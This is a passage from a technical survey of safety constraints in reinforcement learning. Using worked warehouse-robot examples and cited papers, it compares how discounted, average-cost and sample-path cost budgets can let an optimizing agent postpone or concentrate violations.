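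A more direct approach is to model the end of the run and add up costs without discounting. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) does this for processes with error states, such as a chemical plant whose pressure goes past the point of explosion. Entering an error state ends the run and adds a cost of 1, so each run's total is either 0 or 1, and the expected total is the probability of ever entering an error state. This holds only if the discount factor for the cost is exactly 1, though the reward can have a different one. If the cost were discounted at 0.99, a plant that was certain to explode at step 1,000 would appear to have a risk of 0.000043.

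### Costs that an agent can put off

If the run might end at any moment, a cost that the agent postpones may never fall due. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, show where this leads in an example with two states. The agent can stay in the first state for free or move to the second at a cost of 1. It has to reach the second state with probability one, and it tries to keep its discounted cost as low as possible. If it moves with probability p at each step, the discounted cost is

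p/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is 0.99 for p = 0.5, 0.50 for p = 0.01 and 0.0099 for p = 0.0001. The undiscounted cost is always 1, since the agent moves exactly once. No policy is optimal, because the agent can always improve its score by waiting longer on average, but it fails the task if it waits forever. The policy with p = 0.0001 would also meet the running example's discounted budget of 0.01, even though it is certain to commit a violation, after an average wait of 10,000 steps.

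Savas and colleagues also give an example in which discounting changes the path that an agent takes. A vehicle has to deliver a package across a grid where adversaries may attack it. The squares on the shortest route have a cost of 4 for the risk of attack, those between the obstacles and the target have a cost of 2, and all others have a cost of 1. The researchers compared three ways of planning the trip:

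- When they discounted both the risk and the reward for arriving, the vehicle took a path through the high-risk squares. A later arrival was worth less, so speed became more important than the task required.
- When they discounted neither, the vehicle took a path with the lowest total risk, but it passed through more of the medium-risk squares than necessary.
- When they discounted only the risk, using an approximate method with a factor of 0.9, the vehicle achieved the same total risk with the fewest medium-risk squares.

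The third result favours discounting, which helped to choose between paths with equal total risk. The approximate method also limits the incentive to wait, because it discounts the cost of each square according to the earliest time the vehicle could reach it. The vehicle therefore can't reduce a square's discounted cost by arriving later.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the agent never reaches its goal. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. Each step costs one more than the number of the current position, so the trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The agent can also stay at position 0 by pushing against the end of the line, which costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the total cost of staying is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying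 costs 10 and the trip costs 11.4, so the best discounted policy is to stay. The same happens for any factor below about 0.916.

Georgiev and colleagues prove that, in a wide class of planning problems, whenever an agent can either reach its goal or go round in a loop, some choice of step costs and discount factor makes the best discounted policy miss the goal. They acknowledge that choosing the discount factor carefully could prevent this, but they consider discounting a heuristic and recommend costs that correspond to physical quantities, such as time or energy.

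In these examples, the agent minimizes its discounted cost, whereas in a CMDP it only has to keep that cost below a limit. The discount weights have the same effect in both cases. At γ = 0.99, a trap entered at the start adds at most 100 to the discounted cost, whether the deployment lasts 10,000 steps or ten million.

### Why designers discount anyway

The simplest reason to discount is to keep the total finite. If a policy has a small constant rate of violations, its expected number of violations grows without limit as the run gets longer. Two such policies have infinite total cost, so the total can't show which is safer. Georgiev and colleagues describe discounting as the preferred solution in reinforcement learning and trace it to Richard Bellman, who introduced dynamic programming in the 1950s. They note that planning methods usually avoid the problem by ending the run when the agent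 reaches its goal, after which no more costs accrue.

A second reason is that discounting makes future costs easier to calculate and learn. Write V(s) for the expected discounted cost of following a policy from state s. It satisfies an equation that links each state to the next:

V(s) = (expected cost of the next step) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

A learner can start with any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side and use the result as its next guess. If two guesses differ by at most some amount in every state, one update leaves them differing by at most γ times that amount. This makes the update a contraction, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting guess, and each update multiplies the error by at most γ. Without discounting, this guarantee is lost. For example, in a state where the robot waits forever at no cost, the equation becomes V = V, which any number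 satisfies.

The discount factor γ shrinks both the learner's error with each update and the weight of harm with each later step. Suppose the learner starts with a guess of zero, so that its error is at most 100, and the error must fall to 0.01. With γ = 0.99, this takes at most 917 updates, the same as the number of clean steps after which the constraint stops ruling anything out. With γ = 0.9999, which matches the 10,000-step lifetime, reducing the error by the same proportion may take about 92,000 updates. Giving late harm more weight can therefore slow learning. These figures apply to exact calculations. An agent that learns from random experience also has to average out noise, and a longer horizon makes each estimate depend on more uncertain steps.

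Designers who discount for these reasons often still judge the trained agent by its undiscounted cost, as Tetteh and Fleming do. With γ = 0.99, the 25 violations they allow in 1,000 steps correspond to a discounted budget of 2.5. Within that budget, an agent could have an expected 2.5 violations if they all came at the start of the episode, or 633 if they all came at the end. The discounted budget matches the intended 25 if violations are spread evenly, which is plausible for a robot that runs at a steady speed but much less likely when parts wear out or the danger increases during the run.

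### When the budget is exactly zero

A budget of zero avoids all of these problems. Costs can't be negative and every weight is above zero, so the discounted sum is zero only if the expected cost at each step is zero. If costs are 0 or 1, the probability of a violation must then be zero at every step, for any γ between 0 and 1. The budget also doesn't grow over time, because zero divided by γ is still zero. Policy B's discounted sum of 0.0043 exceeds a zero budget, and so do the sums of the other three policies.

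This exception depends on knowing the cost exactly. If the agent's estimate of the discounted cost can be off by 0.001, it can't distinguish a perfectly safe policy from one under which the seal starts to leak at step 1,146 and never stops. In practice, a zero budget with a learned cost estimate has the same weakness as a small positive budget.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use discounting in a way that takes advantage of the exception and avoids the difficulty with estimates. They first identify a small region in which a simple controller can keep the system safe forever. They then train a backup policy to reach that region safely from as many other states as possible. The policy scores β^N if it arrives safely after N steps, where β is a discount factor, and zero if it fails. With β = 0.99, a state 1,000 steps from the region scores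 0.000043, while a state with no safe route scores zero. Changing β changes the positive scores but not which states have them. Discounting therefore rewards the policy for arriving quickly while preserving the distinction between states with a safe route and states without one.

The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the learned scores. At each step, the software simulates the backup policy for a fixed time ahead and adjusts the agent's action so that a safe return stays possible. If the model of the system is correct, training errors can't make the controller accept an unsafe action. They can make the backup policy less effective, which leaves the agent fewer states to work in.

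Yun and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a vehicle that had to stay in its lane and a quadrotor that had to stay below a ceiling. In both tasks, the path that earned the most reward led outside the safe area. They trained ten agents for each task and ran each one for 1,000 episodes, with no violations. Two standard methods that limit expected cost stayed within the safe area in 30.0% and 64.2% of the vehicle episodes. When the researchers took the trained quadrotor agents and removed the layer that adjusts their actions, no episode remained safe.

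Their guarantee applies to systems that respond to each action in a known, non-random way. With randomness, a positive score means only that the agent has some chance of reaching safety, and discounting can again favour the wrong choice. With β = 0.99, a route that is certain to reach safety after 100 steps scores 0.366. A gamble that reaches safety in one step half the time and ends in failure otherwise scores 0.495, so an agent that maximizes its score would take the gamble. Randomness can also make a zero budget impossible to meet. In the system Yan and colleagues simulated, a large enough disturbance can push the state out of range at any step, whatever the controller does.

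## Average-cost budgets and the harm done before the long run

Policy B passed the episodic and discounted tests because both give little or no weight to late steps. The average-cost constraint divides the total cost of N steps by N, so step 9,000 counts as much as step 3. Policy B violates at every step after the first 1,000, so its long-run average is 1, which is 10,000 times the budget of 0.0001.

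As N grows, however, the weight 1/N of each step shrinks to zero, and so does the combined weight of any fixed number of steps. Policy C violates at each of its first 1,000 steps and then never again. Its average over N steps is 1,000/N, which tends to zero, so policy C meets any average-cost budget, even zero.

| Policy | Average over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Over 10 million steps | Long-run average |
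|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The average for policy C falls to the budget after 10 million steps, or 1,000 lifetimes. An agent could even commit a violation at every one of the 10,000 steps in its deployment and still have a long-run average of zero, if it would have stopped afterwards.

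If the designer also measures reward by its long-run average, the agent will accept any amount of early harm for the smallest permanent gain. Suppose the warehouse robot can tune its controller carefully or roughly. Either way, tuning takes 1,000 steps and earns nothing. Careful tuning causes no violations, and the robot then earns 1 per step. Rough tuning causes a violation at every step, and the robot then earns 1.0001 per step. Both have a long-run average cost of zero, so rough tuning is the better policy by this measure because its average reward is higher. Over the robot's lifetime, rough tuning earns 9,000 × 0.0001 = 0.9 more reward than careful tuning and causes 1,000 more violations.

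A fatal failure also adds nothing to the long-run average cost if the model charges it only once. A robot that wrecks itself at step 3,000 has an average cost of 1/N over N steps, which tends to zero, whereas a robot that scrapes a shelf every 5,000 steps has an average cost of 0.0002 and exceeds the budget. A wrecked robot earns no more reward, but that loss does not always deter the agent from risking a wreck. Suppose the robot can make a single trip down a steep ramp to a floor where it earns 1.02 per step instead of 1, with a 1% chance of a fall that destroys it. Taking the ramp gives an average reward of 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 and an average cost of zero, so the best policy takes it. Charging the wreck at every later step would raise the average cost to 0.01, a hundred times the budget.

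### What the average leaves out

For a stationary policy, an exact formula relates the long-run average cost to the expected total cost over a finite lifetime. Let g be the policy's average cost, s_t the state at step t, and h the policy's bias function, which measures how much the starting state affects the total cost. If h is 5 higher in one state than in another, an agent that starts in the first state can expect 5 more violations in total, however long it runs.

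The bias satisfies a Bellman equation, which Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, use for reward and cost alike. Averaged over the policy's choice of action, it reads

g + h(s) = (expected cost of the next step) + (expected h of the next state)

The expected cost of one step is therefore g, plus the bias of the current state, minus the expected bias of the next. When these are added up over L steps, every bias term except the first and the last cancels:

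E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{L−1}] = gL + h(s_0) − E[h(s_L)]

Policy C becomes stationary if the state includes a counter that stops at 1,000. Its average cost g is 0, and its bias is the number of violations still to come, which is 1,000 at the start and 0 once the counter has stopped. The formula gives 0 × 10,000 + 1,000 − 0 = 1,000 violations. For policy B, g is 1 and the bias at the start is −1,000, because the agent commits no violations in the first 1,000 steps and one at every step after that. The total is 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. An average-cost constraint limits g but not the bias terms.

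The span of h is the difference between its highest and lowest values. The two bias terms together change the total by at most the span, so the average over L steps is within span/L of the long-run average g. The average-cost constraint is informative about a lifetime of L steps if span/L is small compared with the budget. With a span of 1,000 and a budget of 0.0001, L has to be well above 10 million. A designer who tolerates M expected violations in L steps can guarantee that limit if gL plus the span is at most M.

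The span is much smaller when the system recovers quickly. Suppose the robot's wheel jams with probability 0.00001 at each step. A jammed robot blocks an aisle, which is a violation at every step, and frees itself with probability 0.1 per step. Its average cost is then just under 0.0001, and the span is about 10. Over 10,000 steps, a robot that starts in working order has an expected 0.999 violations, almost exactly what the average implies, while one that starts with a jammed wheel has an expected 11. The average is therefore a good guide for this robot if somebody checks the wheel before deployment.

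Communication networks fit the average-cost constraint even better. Singh and colleagues describe a battery-powered transmitter that must minimize power use while keeping its average queue of waiting packets below a limit. If it makes 1,000 decisions per second, it makes 86.4 million in a day, so an initial backlog that adds 5,000 to the sum of queue lengths raises the day's average by only 0.00006 packets. A long queue is also a temporary nuisance, so a low average is most of what the operator wants.

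### The limit as the discount factor approaches 1

A similar calculation shows how the average relates to the discounted cost. If V is the policy's expected discounted cost, then

(1−γ)V = g + (1−γ)(h(s_0) − h̄)

where h̄ is a weighted average of the expected bias at later steps. The difference between (1−γ)V and g is therefore at most the span divided by the effective horizon, just as the average over L steps differs from g by at most the span divided by L. Wei, Liu and Ying (2022), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a bound of this kind to solve average-cost problems by way of discounted ones. As γ approaches 1, the difference disappears, provided that the policy is fixed and stationary and the number of states is finite. The conditions that Zhang and Ross add, which make every policy settle into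 a single long-run pattern, ensure that the limit is the same from every starting state.

For policy C, (1−γ)V is 1 − γ^1000, which is 0.99996 for γ = 0.99 and 0.095 for γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.9999, the effective horizon matches the 10,000-step lifetime, and policy C still violates the discounted constraint by a wide margin. The measured early harm falls to 0.0001 only at an effective horizon of about 10 million steps, and it reaches 0 only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

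No single γ is close enough to 1 for every policy. With γ = 0.9999 and the matching budget of 1, policy B violates the discounted constraint, but a similar policy whose violations begin at step 92,100 and never stop would satisfy it. Zhang and Ross cite Blackwell's 1962 theorem that, in problems without a budget, a policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest average reward when γ is close enough to 1. With a budget, however, a policy that exactly uses up its discounted budget can still exceed the average budget by up to the span divided by the effective horizon. Zhang and Ross add that current deep learning algorithms typically break down when γ gets too close to 1.

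Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, therefore work with the average directly. They argue that discounted costs lead algorithms towards policies that are "short-term safe but not long-term". Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, cite them for the more exact claim that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding limit on average cost. For example, Policy B with γ = 0.99 uses less than half of its discounted budget but has the highest possible average cost.

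The ACPO algorithm improves a neural network policy in small steps. At each update it looks for the policy with the greatest estimated gain in average reward among those that are close to the old policy and have a predicted average cost within the limit. The new policy must stay close to the old one because the predictions come from data that the old policy collected. An earlier method for discounted costs, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), works the same way, but its guarantee becomes meaningless as γ approaches 1. Agnihotri and colleagues derive a replacement that depends on how quickly the system settles into its long-run pattern. Their guarantee allows each new policy to exceed the cost limit by a bounded amount. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step that mainly reduces cost.

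The ACPO paper compares its algorithm with five others in simulated tasks, using a discount factor of γ = 0.999 for the methods that need one. In a task where a point-like agent gathers objects, ACPO earned 52.5% more average reward than CPO and exceeded the cost limit no more than CPO did. With a four-legged robot in the same task, the advantage was 41.1%, and ACPO met the limit. In the two tasks with the largest state spaces, ACPO exceeded the limit but still did better than the other methods.

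These results show that ACPO is a good optimizer, but they provide little evidence about long-term safety. Each evaluation run lasted 1,000 steps, the effective horizon of the discounted methods at γ = 0.999, so harm that begins beyond that horizon would not have appeared in the test. A competing average-reward method with a cost multiplier also had no discount factor, but it broke the cost limit in several tasks and earned less reward than ACPO, so removing the discount can't fully explain ACPO's success.

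### Learning without resets

An agent that has to learn during its deployment resembles policy C, because it does most harm at the beginning, when it knows least. Researchers again measure its regret and net overrun, now over T steps without a reset. For regret, they compare its total reward with T times the best average reward that any policy can achieve within the budget. For net overrun, they compare its total cost with T times the budget.

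The usual approach to learning fails here if the agent applies it to reward alone. Many algorithms are optimistic. They act on whichever model allows the most reward among those that fit the data so far, so that they either earn that reward or learn that the model was wrong. Singh and colleagues give an example with two states, where the second state brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step and the first brings neither. One action in the first state leads to the second with an unknown probability θ above 0.5, while every other move is equally likely to lead to either state. An optimistic learner soon settles on that action, and its average cost becomes 2θ/(1+2θ). If θ is 0.75 and the budget is 0.55, the average cost is 0.6. The overrun then grows by 500 every 10,000 steps, and more data doesn't stop it because the learner is already right about the reward.

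Their remedy is to choose a model and a policy together, so that the policy would meet the budget if the model were true. The agent is still optimistic, but about both reward and cost. They prove that its expected regret and expected overrun both grow at most as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. They also show that a designer can reduce one at the expense of the other, and that no algorithm can make a weighted sum of the two grow more slowly than √T.

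Chen and colleagues improve on this for ergodic processes. In learning theory, "ergodic" has a stricter meaning than Wachi and colleagues gave it. It means that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy, so it explores without trying to. The algorithm divides the run into blocks, measures the cost in each, and raises a multiplier on cost whenever the measured cost exceeds a target slightly below the budget. The lower target lets the agent offset its early overrun. Regret grows as √T, while the overrun stays below a constant however long the run lasts.

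A larger safety margin can reduce the overrun to zero. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) present an optimistic algorithm for ergodic processes. Its margin is widest at the start and shrinks as the agent collects data, and its regret is also of order √T. The algorithm by Wei and colleagues saves memory by not building a model of the environment, and it achieves zero overrun with regret of order T^(5/6).

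"Zero" in these theorems means the total cost after T steps is no more than T times the budget. Wei and colleagues prove this only for the expected value. The agent may violate the constraint often at first, as long as it compensates later. Policy C passes this test too. Under a budget of 0.0001 per step, its overrun is 999 after 10,000 steps, then shrinks by 0.0001 with every step that incurs no cost and reaches zero after 10 million steps.

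The theorems also apply only to long runs. Wei and colleagues require more than 10^16 steps, or a trillion lifetimes of 10,000 steps, even for a process with two states and two actions and the most favourable constants. For a run of 10,000 steps, their formula would tighten the limit by more than 30 per step, although no step can contribute more than 1. Aggarwal and colleagues' algorithm requires some policy to have an average cost below the budget by at least a minimum amount, which falls as T grows. With ten states, five actions and T = 10,000, that minimum is above 0.6. In the running example, even a policy that never violates is only 0.0001 below the budget.

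### A running tally and the Huber penalty

Many practical processes are not ergodic, since a careful agent can avoid some states altogether. Chen and colleagues also study the broader class of weakly communicating processes, in which each state can be reached from every other under some policy, except for states that the agent soon leaves for good under every policy. They give an efficient algorithm for this class with regret and overrun of order T^(2/3), and another that achieves order √T for both but requires solving a planning problem with no known efficient method.

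Yu and colleagues closed this gap in September 2026 with SA-CVI-UCB, an efficient algorithm that achieves √T for both with high probability. It applies to problems with finitely many states and known costs. Some earlier efficient methods for weakly communicating processes combine reward and cost through a multiplier, which they keep adjusting as they learn. Each adjustment changes the reward the agent plans for, and therefore the value of every state, while the agent is still estimating those values. Yu and colleagues attribute these methods' slower rates to this extra variation.

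Their algorithm instead tracks past costs in the state, using a tally z that starts at zero. At each step, z rises by the cost of that step and falls by the budgeted rate, and the agent receives the ordinary reward minus the increase in a penalty Φ(z). The agent has nothing new to learn, because the rule for the reward never changes and the agent knows exactly how each action will move the tally.

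The penalty is a Huber function, which is flat below zero, then quadratic, then a straight line:

Φ(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0

Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) if 0 < z ≤ W

Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) if z > W

Yu and colleagues set W to √T and the maximum slope Λ to 2/m, where m is a known margin by which some policy stays below the budget. If T = 10,000 and m = 0.02, W and Λ are both 100. Under the looser budget in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, 0.025 per step, each violation raises the tally by 0.975 and each clean step lowers it by 0.025. The penalty for a violation is zero when the tally is at −5, about 10 units of reward at 10, about 49 at 50, and 97.5 above 100.

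The straight part keeps the penalty for a single step bounded. With a purely quadratic penalty, the penalty for a violation would keep growing with the tally, and so would the errors in the agent's estimates. The straight part must still be steep enough that the penalty outweighs what the agent gains from a violation, so its slope depends on the margin.

Each step's penalty is the change in Φ, so the penalties over the whole run add up to Φ of the final tally. An agent that exceeds its budget by 50 early on can therefore recover every penalty with 2,000 clean steps. This suits a limit on average cost, but if the violations are injuries, the later clean steps don't undo them.

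The agent plans in blocks of √T steps, carrying its state and its tally from one block to the next. Each plan gives no value to anything after the block ends, which brings back the boundary effect from the episodic setting. In a 10,000-step run the blocks are 100 steps long, so the robot could again end every block on the wet ramp. The guarantee still holds because there are only √T blocks, and each boundary can do only limited damage in a weakly communicating process.

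Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small simulated problem in ten runs of 32,000 steps each. Its regret and overrun both grew more slowly than the number of steps. Chen and colleagues' efficient algorithm earned more reward than the best policy that stayed within the budget, but only because its overrun kept growing in proportion to time.

### The rates over one lifetime

The table sets out the guarantees, without logarithms or factors that depend on the problem.

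| Algorithm | Type of process | Regret | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Single long-run pattern under every policy | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Wei and colleagues | Ergodic | T^(5/6) | Zero for very large T |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Ergodic | √T | Zero for large T |
| Chen and colleagues, policy optimization | Ergodic | √T | Constant |
| Chen and colleagues, efficient planning | Weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
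| Chen and colleagues, inefficient planning | Weakly communicating | √T | √T |
| Yu and colleagues, SA-CVI-UCB | Weakly communicating | √T | √T |

If the total overrun grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the average overrun per step approaches zero, so all of these algorithms meet an average-cost budget in the long run. The total can still keep growing. At 10,000 steps, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is 464, while the designer in the running example tolerates one violation. At 100 million steps, an overrun of √T averages only 0.0001 per step but totals 10,000.

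The omitted factors make the guarantees even weaker. The bound for SA-CVI-UCB includes the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With ten states and five actions this factor is 500, so the bound at 10,000 steps is at least 50,000 violations, five times the number of steps. Even without the span and logarithmic factors, the bound stays at or above the number of steps until the run is longer than 250,000 steps. Such bounds cover the worst possible process, and the simulated results suggest that the algorithm usually does much better. But a designer can't use the bounds to show that a particular 10,000-step deployment will be safe. Similarly, a constant overrun that doesn't grow with T may still be larger than the harm anyone would accept.

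### What weak communication rules out

The weakly communicating assumption rules out traps that the agent could have avoided. If a robot could have stayed in the loading bay but gets permanently wedged in a fire exit, it can't return, so the two states don't communicate. The same holds for a fall down a stairwell or a worn part that nobody can replace. Chen and colleagues note that learning needs this assumption even without a cost limit, and Aggarwal and colleagues describe weakly communicating processes as the largest class in which guarantees for every case are possible. An agent that can learn what an action does only by trying it may enter a trap on its first attempt and then lose reward at every later step.

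Ergodicity here means that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy, so if one state is harmful whatever the agent does there, no policy can avoid harm permanently. The strongest overrun guarantees in the table therefore apply to processes in which the designer can make such harm less frequent but can't eliminate it.

Neither assumption limits how long recovery takes. Suppose a spill leaves the robot unable to work safely until a slow cleaning process finishes, which takes 50,000 steps on average. Every state can still be reached from every other, so the process is weakly communicating and the theorems apply. The long recovery makes the span in their bounds large. But a robot with a lifetime of 10,000 steps will usually reach the end of that lifetime before the cleaning finishes.

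## Expected harm and what a single run experiences

Policies A and D meet the episodic, discounted and average-cost budgets exactly, and each has one expected violation in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. Policy A's small risks compound to a 63.2% chance of at least one violation. Policy D has a 0.01% chance of 10,000 violations and otherwise has none.

| Violations in 10,000 steps | Policy A | Policy D |
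|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0 |
| 2 to 5 | 26.4% | 0 |
| 6 to 9,999 | 0.06% | 0 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.01% |

All three budgets treat the policies alike because each one limits an expected value. The expected number of violations under Policy D is one, but no run under it has exactly one. *SteinGate* (2026), a method that limits the worst outcomes, starts from this problem, noting that a policy can stay within an expected-cost limit by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs.

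Testing doesn't easily reveal the difference either. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers estimate expected cost from a finite number of test runs because they can't average over infinitely many. A designer who tested policy D for 100 full lifetimes would have a 99% chance of seeing no violations.

### A limit on the run itself

A sample-path constraint removes the expectation and limits the average cost of the run itself:

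lim sup (N → ∞) (c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{N−1}) / N ≤ d, with probability one

Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, looked for the policy with the highest expected average reward among those that keep a run's long-run average cost at or below d with probability one. With d = 0.0001, policy A meets this limit because its violations are independent, so by the law of large numbers the average cost along the run converges to 0.0001 with probability one. Policy D does not meet it, because one run in 10,000 has an average cost of 1.

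Every policy that meets the sample-path constraint also meets the expected average-cost constraint, since the mean of numbers that are all at most d is at most d. The reverse is false, as policy D shows, so the sample-path constraint is stricter. But it only limits the average over an endless run, so policy C meets it despite 1,000 early violations. Even policy A has two or more violations in 26.4% of its 10,000-step lifetimes, and in those lifetimes its actual average exceeds the limit.

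### When the two constraints agree

Whether the two constraints agree depends on where a run can end up. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Under a fixed stationary policy, a state is recurrent if the agent is certain to return to it, and transient otherwise. Recurrent states form classes that the agent never leaves after entering. A policy with only one such class is called unichain. Every run of a unichain policy ends up in that class and has the same long-run average cost, so the policy meets both constraints or neither.

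If there are several classes, the average depends on which one the run enters. Policy D has two classes once the state includes the result of its single draw, one for runs with the fault and one for runs without it. In such multichain processes, watching one agent can't show whether its policy meets an expected-cost limit. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes that a single run may not provide data from all relevant parts of the state space.

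The best policy can also differ between the constraints when the agent can move between regions. Suppose a robot works in a warehouse with two halls. In the first, it earns 1 per step and commits a violation at every step. In the second, it earns 0.6 per step without violations. Moving between halls takes one step and earns nothing, and the limit is an average of 0.5 violations per step. Under the expected constraint, the robot can choose a hall with a single coin toss and stay there forever. Its expected average reward is 0.8, and half of all runs consist entirely of violations.

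Under the sample-path constraint, the robot has to divide its time between the halls. If it moves with probability 0.001 at each step, it spends about 1,000 steps in a hall before moving, and every run has an average reward of 0.799 and an average cost just below 0.5. The stricter limit therefore barely reduces the average reward here. Ross and Varadarajan prove that some stationary policy is nearly optimal if at least one policy meets the sample-path constraint and each state can be reached from every other. No stationary policy is exactly optimal in this example, because moving less often always earns slightly more, but a robot that never moves can't use both halls.

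Rarer moves are a worse trade-off over a finite lifetime. If the probability of moving at each step is 0.00001, the average stay is 100,000 steps, so most robots with a 10,000-step lifetime would never change halls. Their violations would look much like those of the robot that tossed a coin once.

### Solving the problem region by region

The two halls were connected, but an agent may also have to choose between regions with no way back. For this case, Ross and Varadarajan proved in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) that if any policy meets the constraint, there is a stationary policy whose reward is as close to optimal as desired. Their proof divides the states into maximal recurrent classes, regions where the agent can keep moving indefinitely, and a set of transient states that it eventually leaves.

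A designer can then solve the problem in two stages. The first is to find the highest average reward a policy can earn in each region while staying within the cost limit there, and to rule out any region where no policy can stay within it. The second is to treat each remaining region's highest average reward as the reward for reaching that region, and to find the best way to reach one of these regions from the transient states.

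Suppose the limit is 0.005 violations per step and the robot has to choose one of three warehouses for good:

- In the first, it has the choice between quick and careful handling from the earlier parcel example, where the best mixture within this limit earns 0.7 per step.
- In the second, it earns 2 per step but has a 1% risk at every step, whatever it does. This is over the limit, so the first stage rules it out.
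- In the third, it earns 0.65 without any risk.

The sample-path optimum is therefore the first warehouse, with a reward of 0.7. Under the expected constraint, the robot can get a higher expected reward by tossing a coin to choose between the second and third. Its expected cost is then 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and its expected reward is 1.325, but half of all robots run at twice the cost limit for their entire deployment.

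*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes a similar way to break up large planning problems, and warns that it depends on the regions being strongly independent. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) replaces the separate calculations with a single linear program, which finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. It also lets the designer require that the run's own average stays within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, instead of with certainty. Policy D passes if the required probability is 99.99% and fails if it is any higher.

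### When the best policy draws lots

An optimizer can choose a policy like D when failures are permanent, even though few designers would tell an agent to draw lots once and act on the result forever. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) study agents that must reach a goal while limiting the probability of ever entering a set of forbidden states. They assume that the agent can't leave the goal or the forbidden states once it enters them. Under that assumption, if each step in a forbidden state has a cost of 1, the long-run average cost equals the probability of ever entering one. In the running example, a budget of 0.0001 would therefore allow one run in 10,000 to fail permanently.

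In their main example, an agent can wait or make an attempt. With one choice of numbers, an attempt has a 9% chance of reaching the goal, a 1% chance of permanent failure and a 90% chance of changing nothing. The limit on the probability of failure is 9%. A stationary policy with any chance of making an attempt will keep making attempts until one reaches the goal or causes permanent failure, so 10% of runs end in failure. This exceeds the limit, so the only stationary policy that meets it is to wait forever, which never reaches the goal.

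The agent does far better with a lottery in which it decides at the start, with probability 0.9, to keep making attempts and otherwise to wait forever. It then reaches the goal in 81% of runs and fails in 9%. Omidi and colleagues prove that the gap between such lotteries and the best stationary policy can come arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points. They also give an algorithm that finds an optimal lottery between two stationary policies.

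The limit holds only before the draw. An agent that has drawn "attempt" has a 10% risk of failure, and one that has drawn "wait" has none. The agent could instead follow the same plan in every run by counting its attempts and stopping after 21. It would then fail in 8.9% of runs and reach the goal in 80.2%, less than one percentage point below the success rate with drawing lots.

### Haviv's objection

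Bellman's principle holds that a policy that is optimal at the start is also optimal from every state it reaches, so an agent that replans halfway through has no reason to change its policy. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that this principle can fail under a limit on expected cost, even when only one policy is optimal.

For example, a fair coin sends an agent permanently to region L or region R. In R, every action has zero cost and zero reward. In L, the agent can choose at each step between an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and an action with neither. The limit on average cost is 0.5.

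| Policy | Average cost in L | Expected average cost | Expected average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost optimum: always take the costly action in L | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sample-path optimum: take it half the time in L | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The expected-cost optimum uses the entire budget in L because R needs none of it. An agent that arrived in L and replanned with the same limit of 0.5 would take the costly action only half the time. Over 10,000 steps in L, the first plan has 10,000 violations and the second about 5,000. If the probability of L and the limit were both 0.0001, the expected-cost optimum would have the same distribution of violations as policy D.

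In Haviv's own example, the other branch makes the limit tighter. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) sets out the example in full. The limit is an average of 0.125 visits to bad states per step. With probability 0.5, the system enters a region where 20% of steps are bad and the agent has no choices. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a region that earns $10 per step and one that earns $20 per step but has 10% bad steps. The $20 region is within the limit on its own, but choosing it would make the overall average 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit. The optimal policy therefore chooses the $10 region, and the agent gives up the extra $10 per step because of harm in a branch it already knows it did not enter.

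### Which policy is right?

The expected-cost optimum can be defended on the grounds that the designer set the limit before the coin toss. Judged from before the toss, the policy meets the limit and earns twice as much as the sample-path policy, which leaves half of the budget unused. Chong and colleagues show that a modified form of Bellman's principle holds if the agent updates its limit along the way. In Haviv's example, the unavoidable region uses up part of the budget, so the limit for the other branch falls from 0.125 to 0.05. In the illustration, the limit in L rises from 0.5 to 1. An agent that replans with the updated limit keeps to its original plan.

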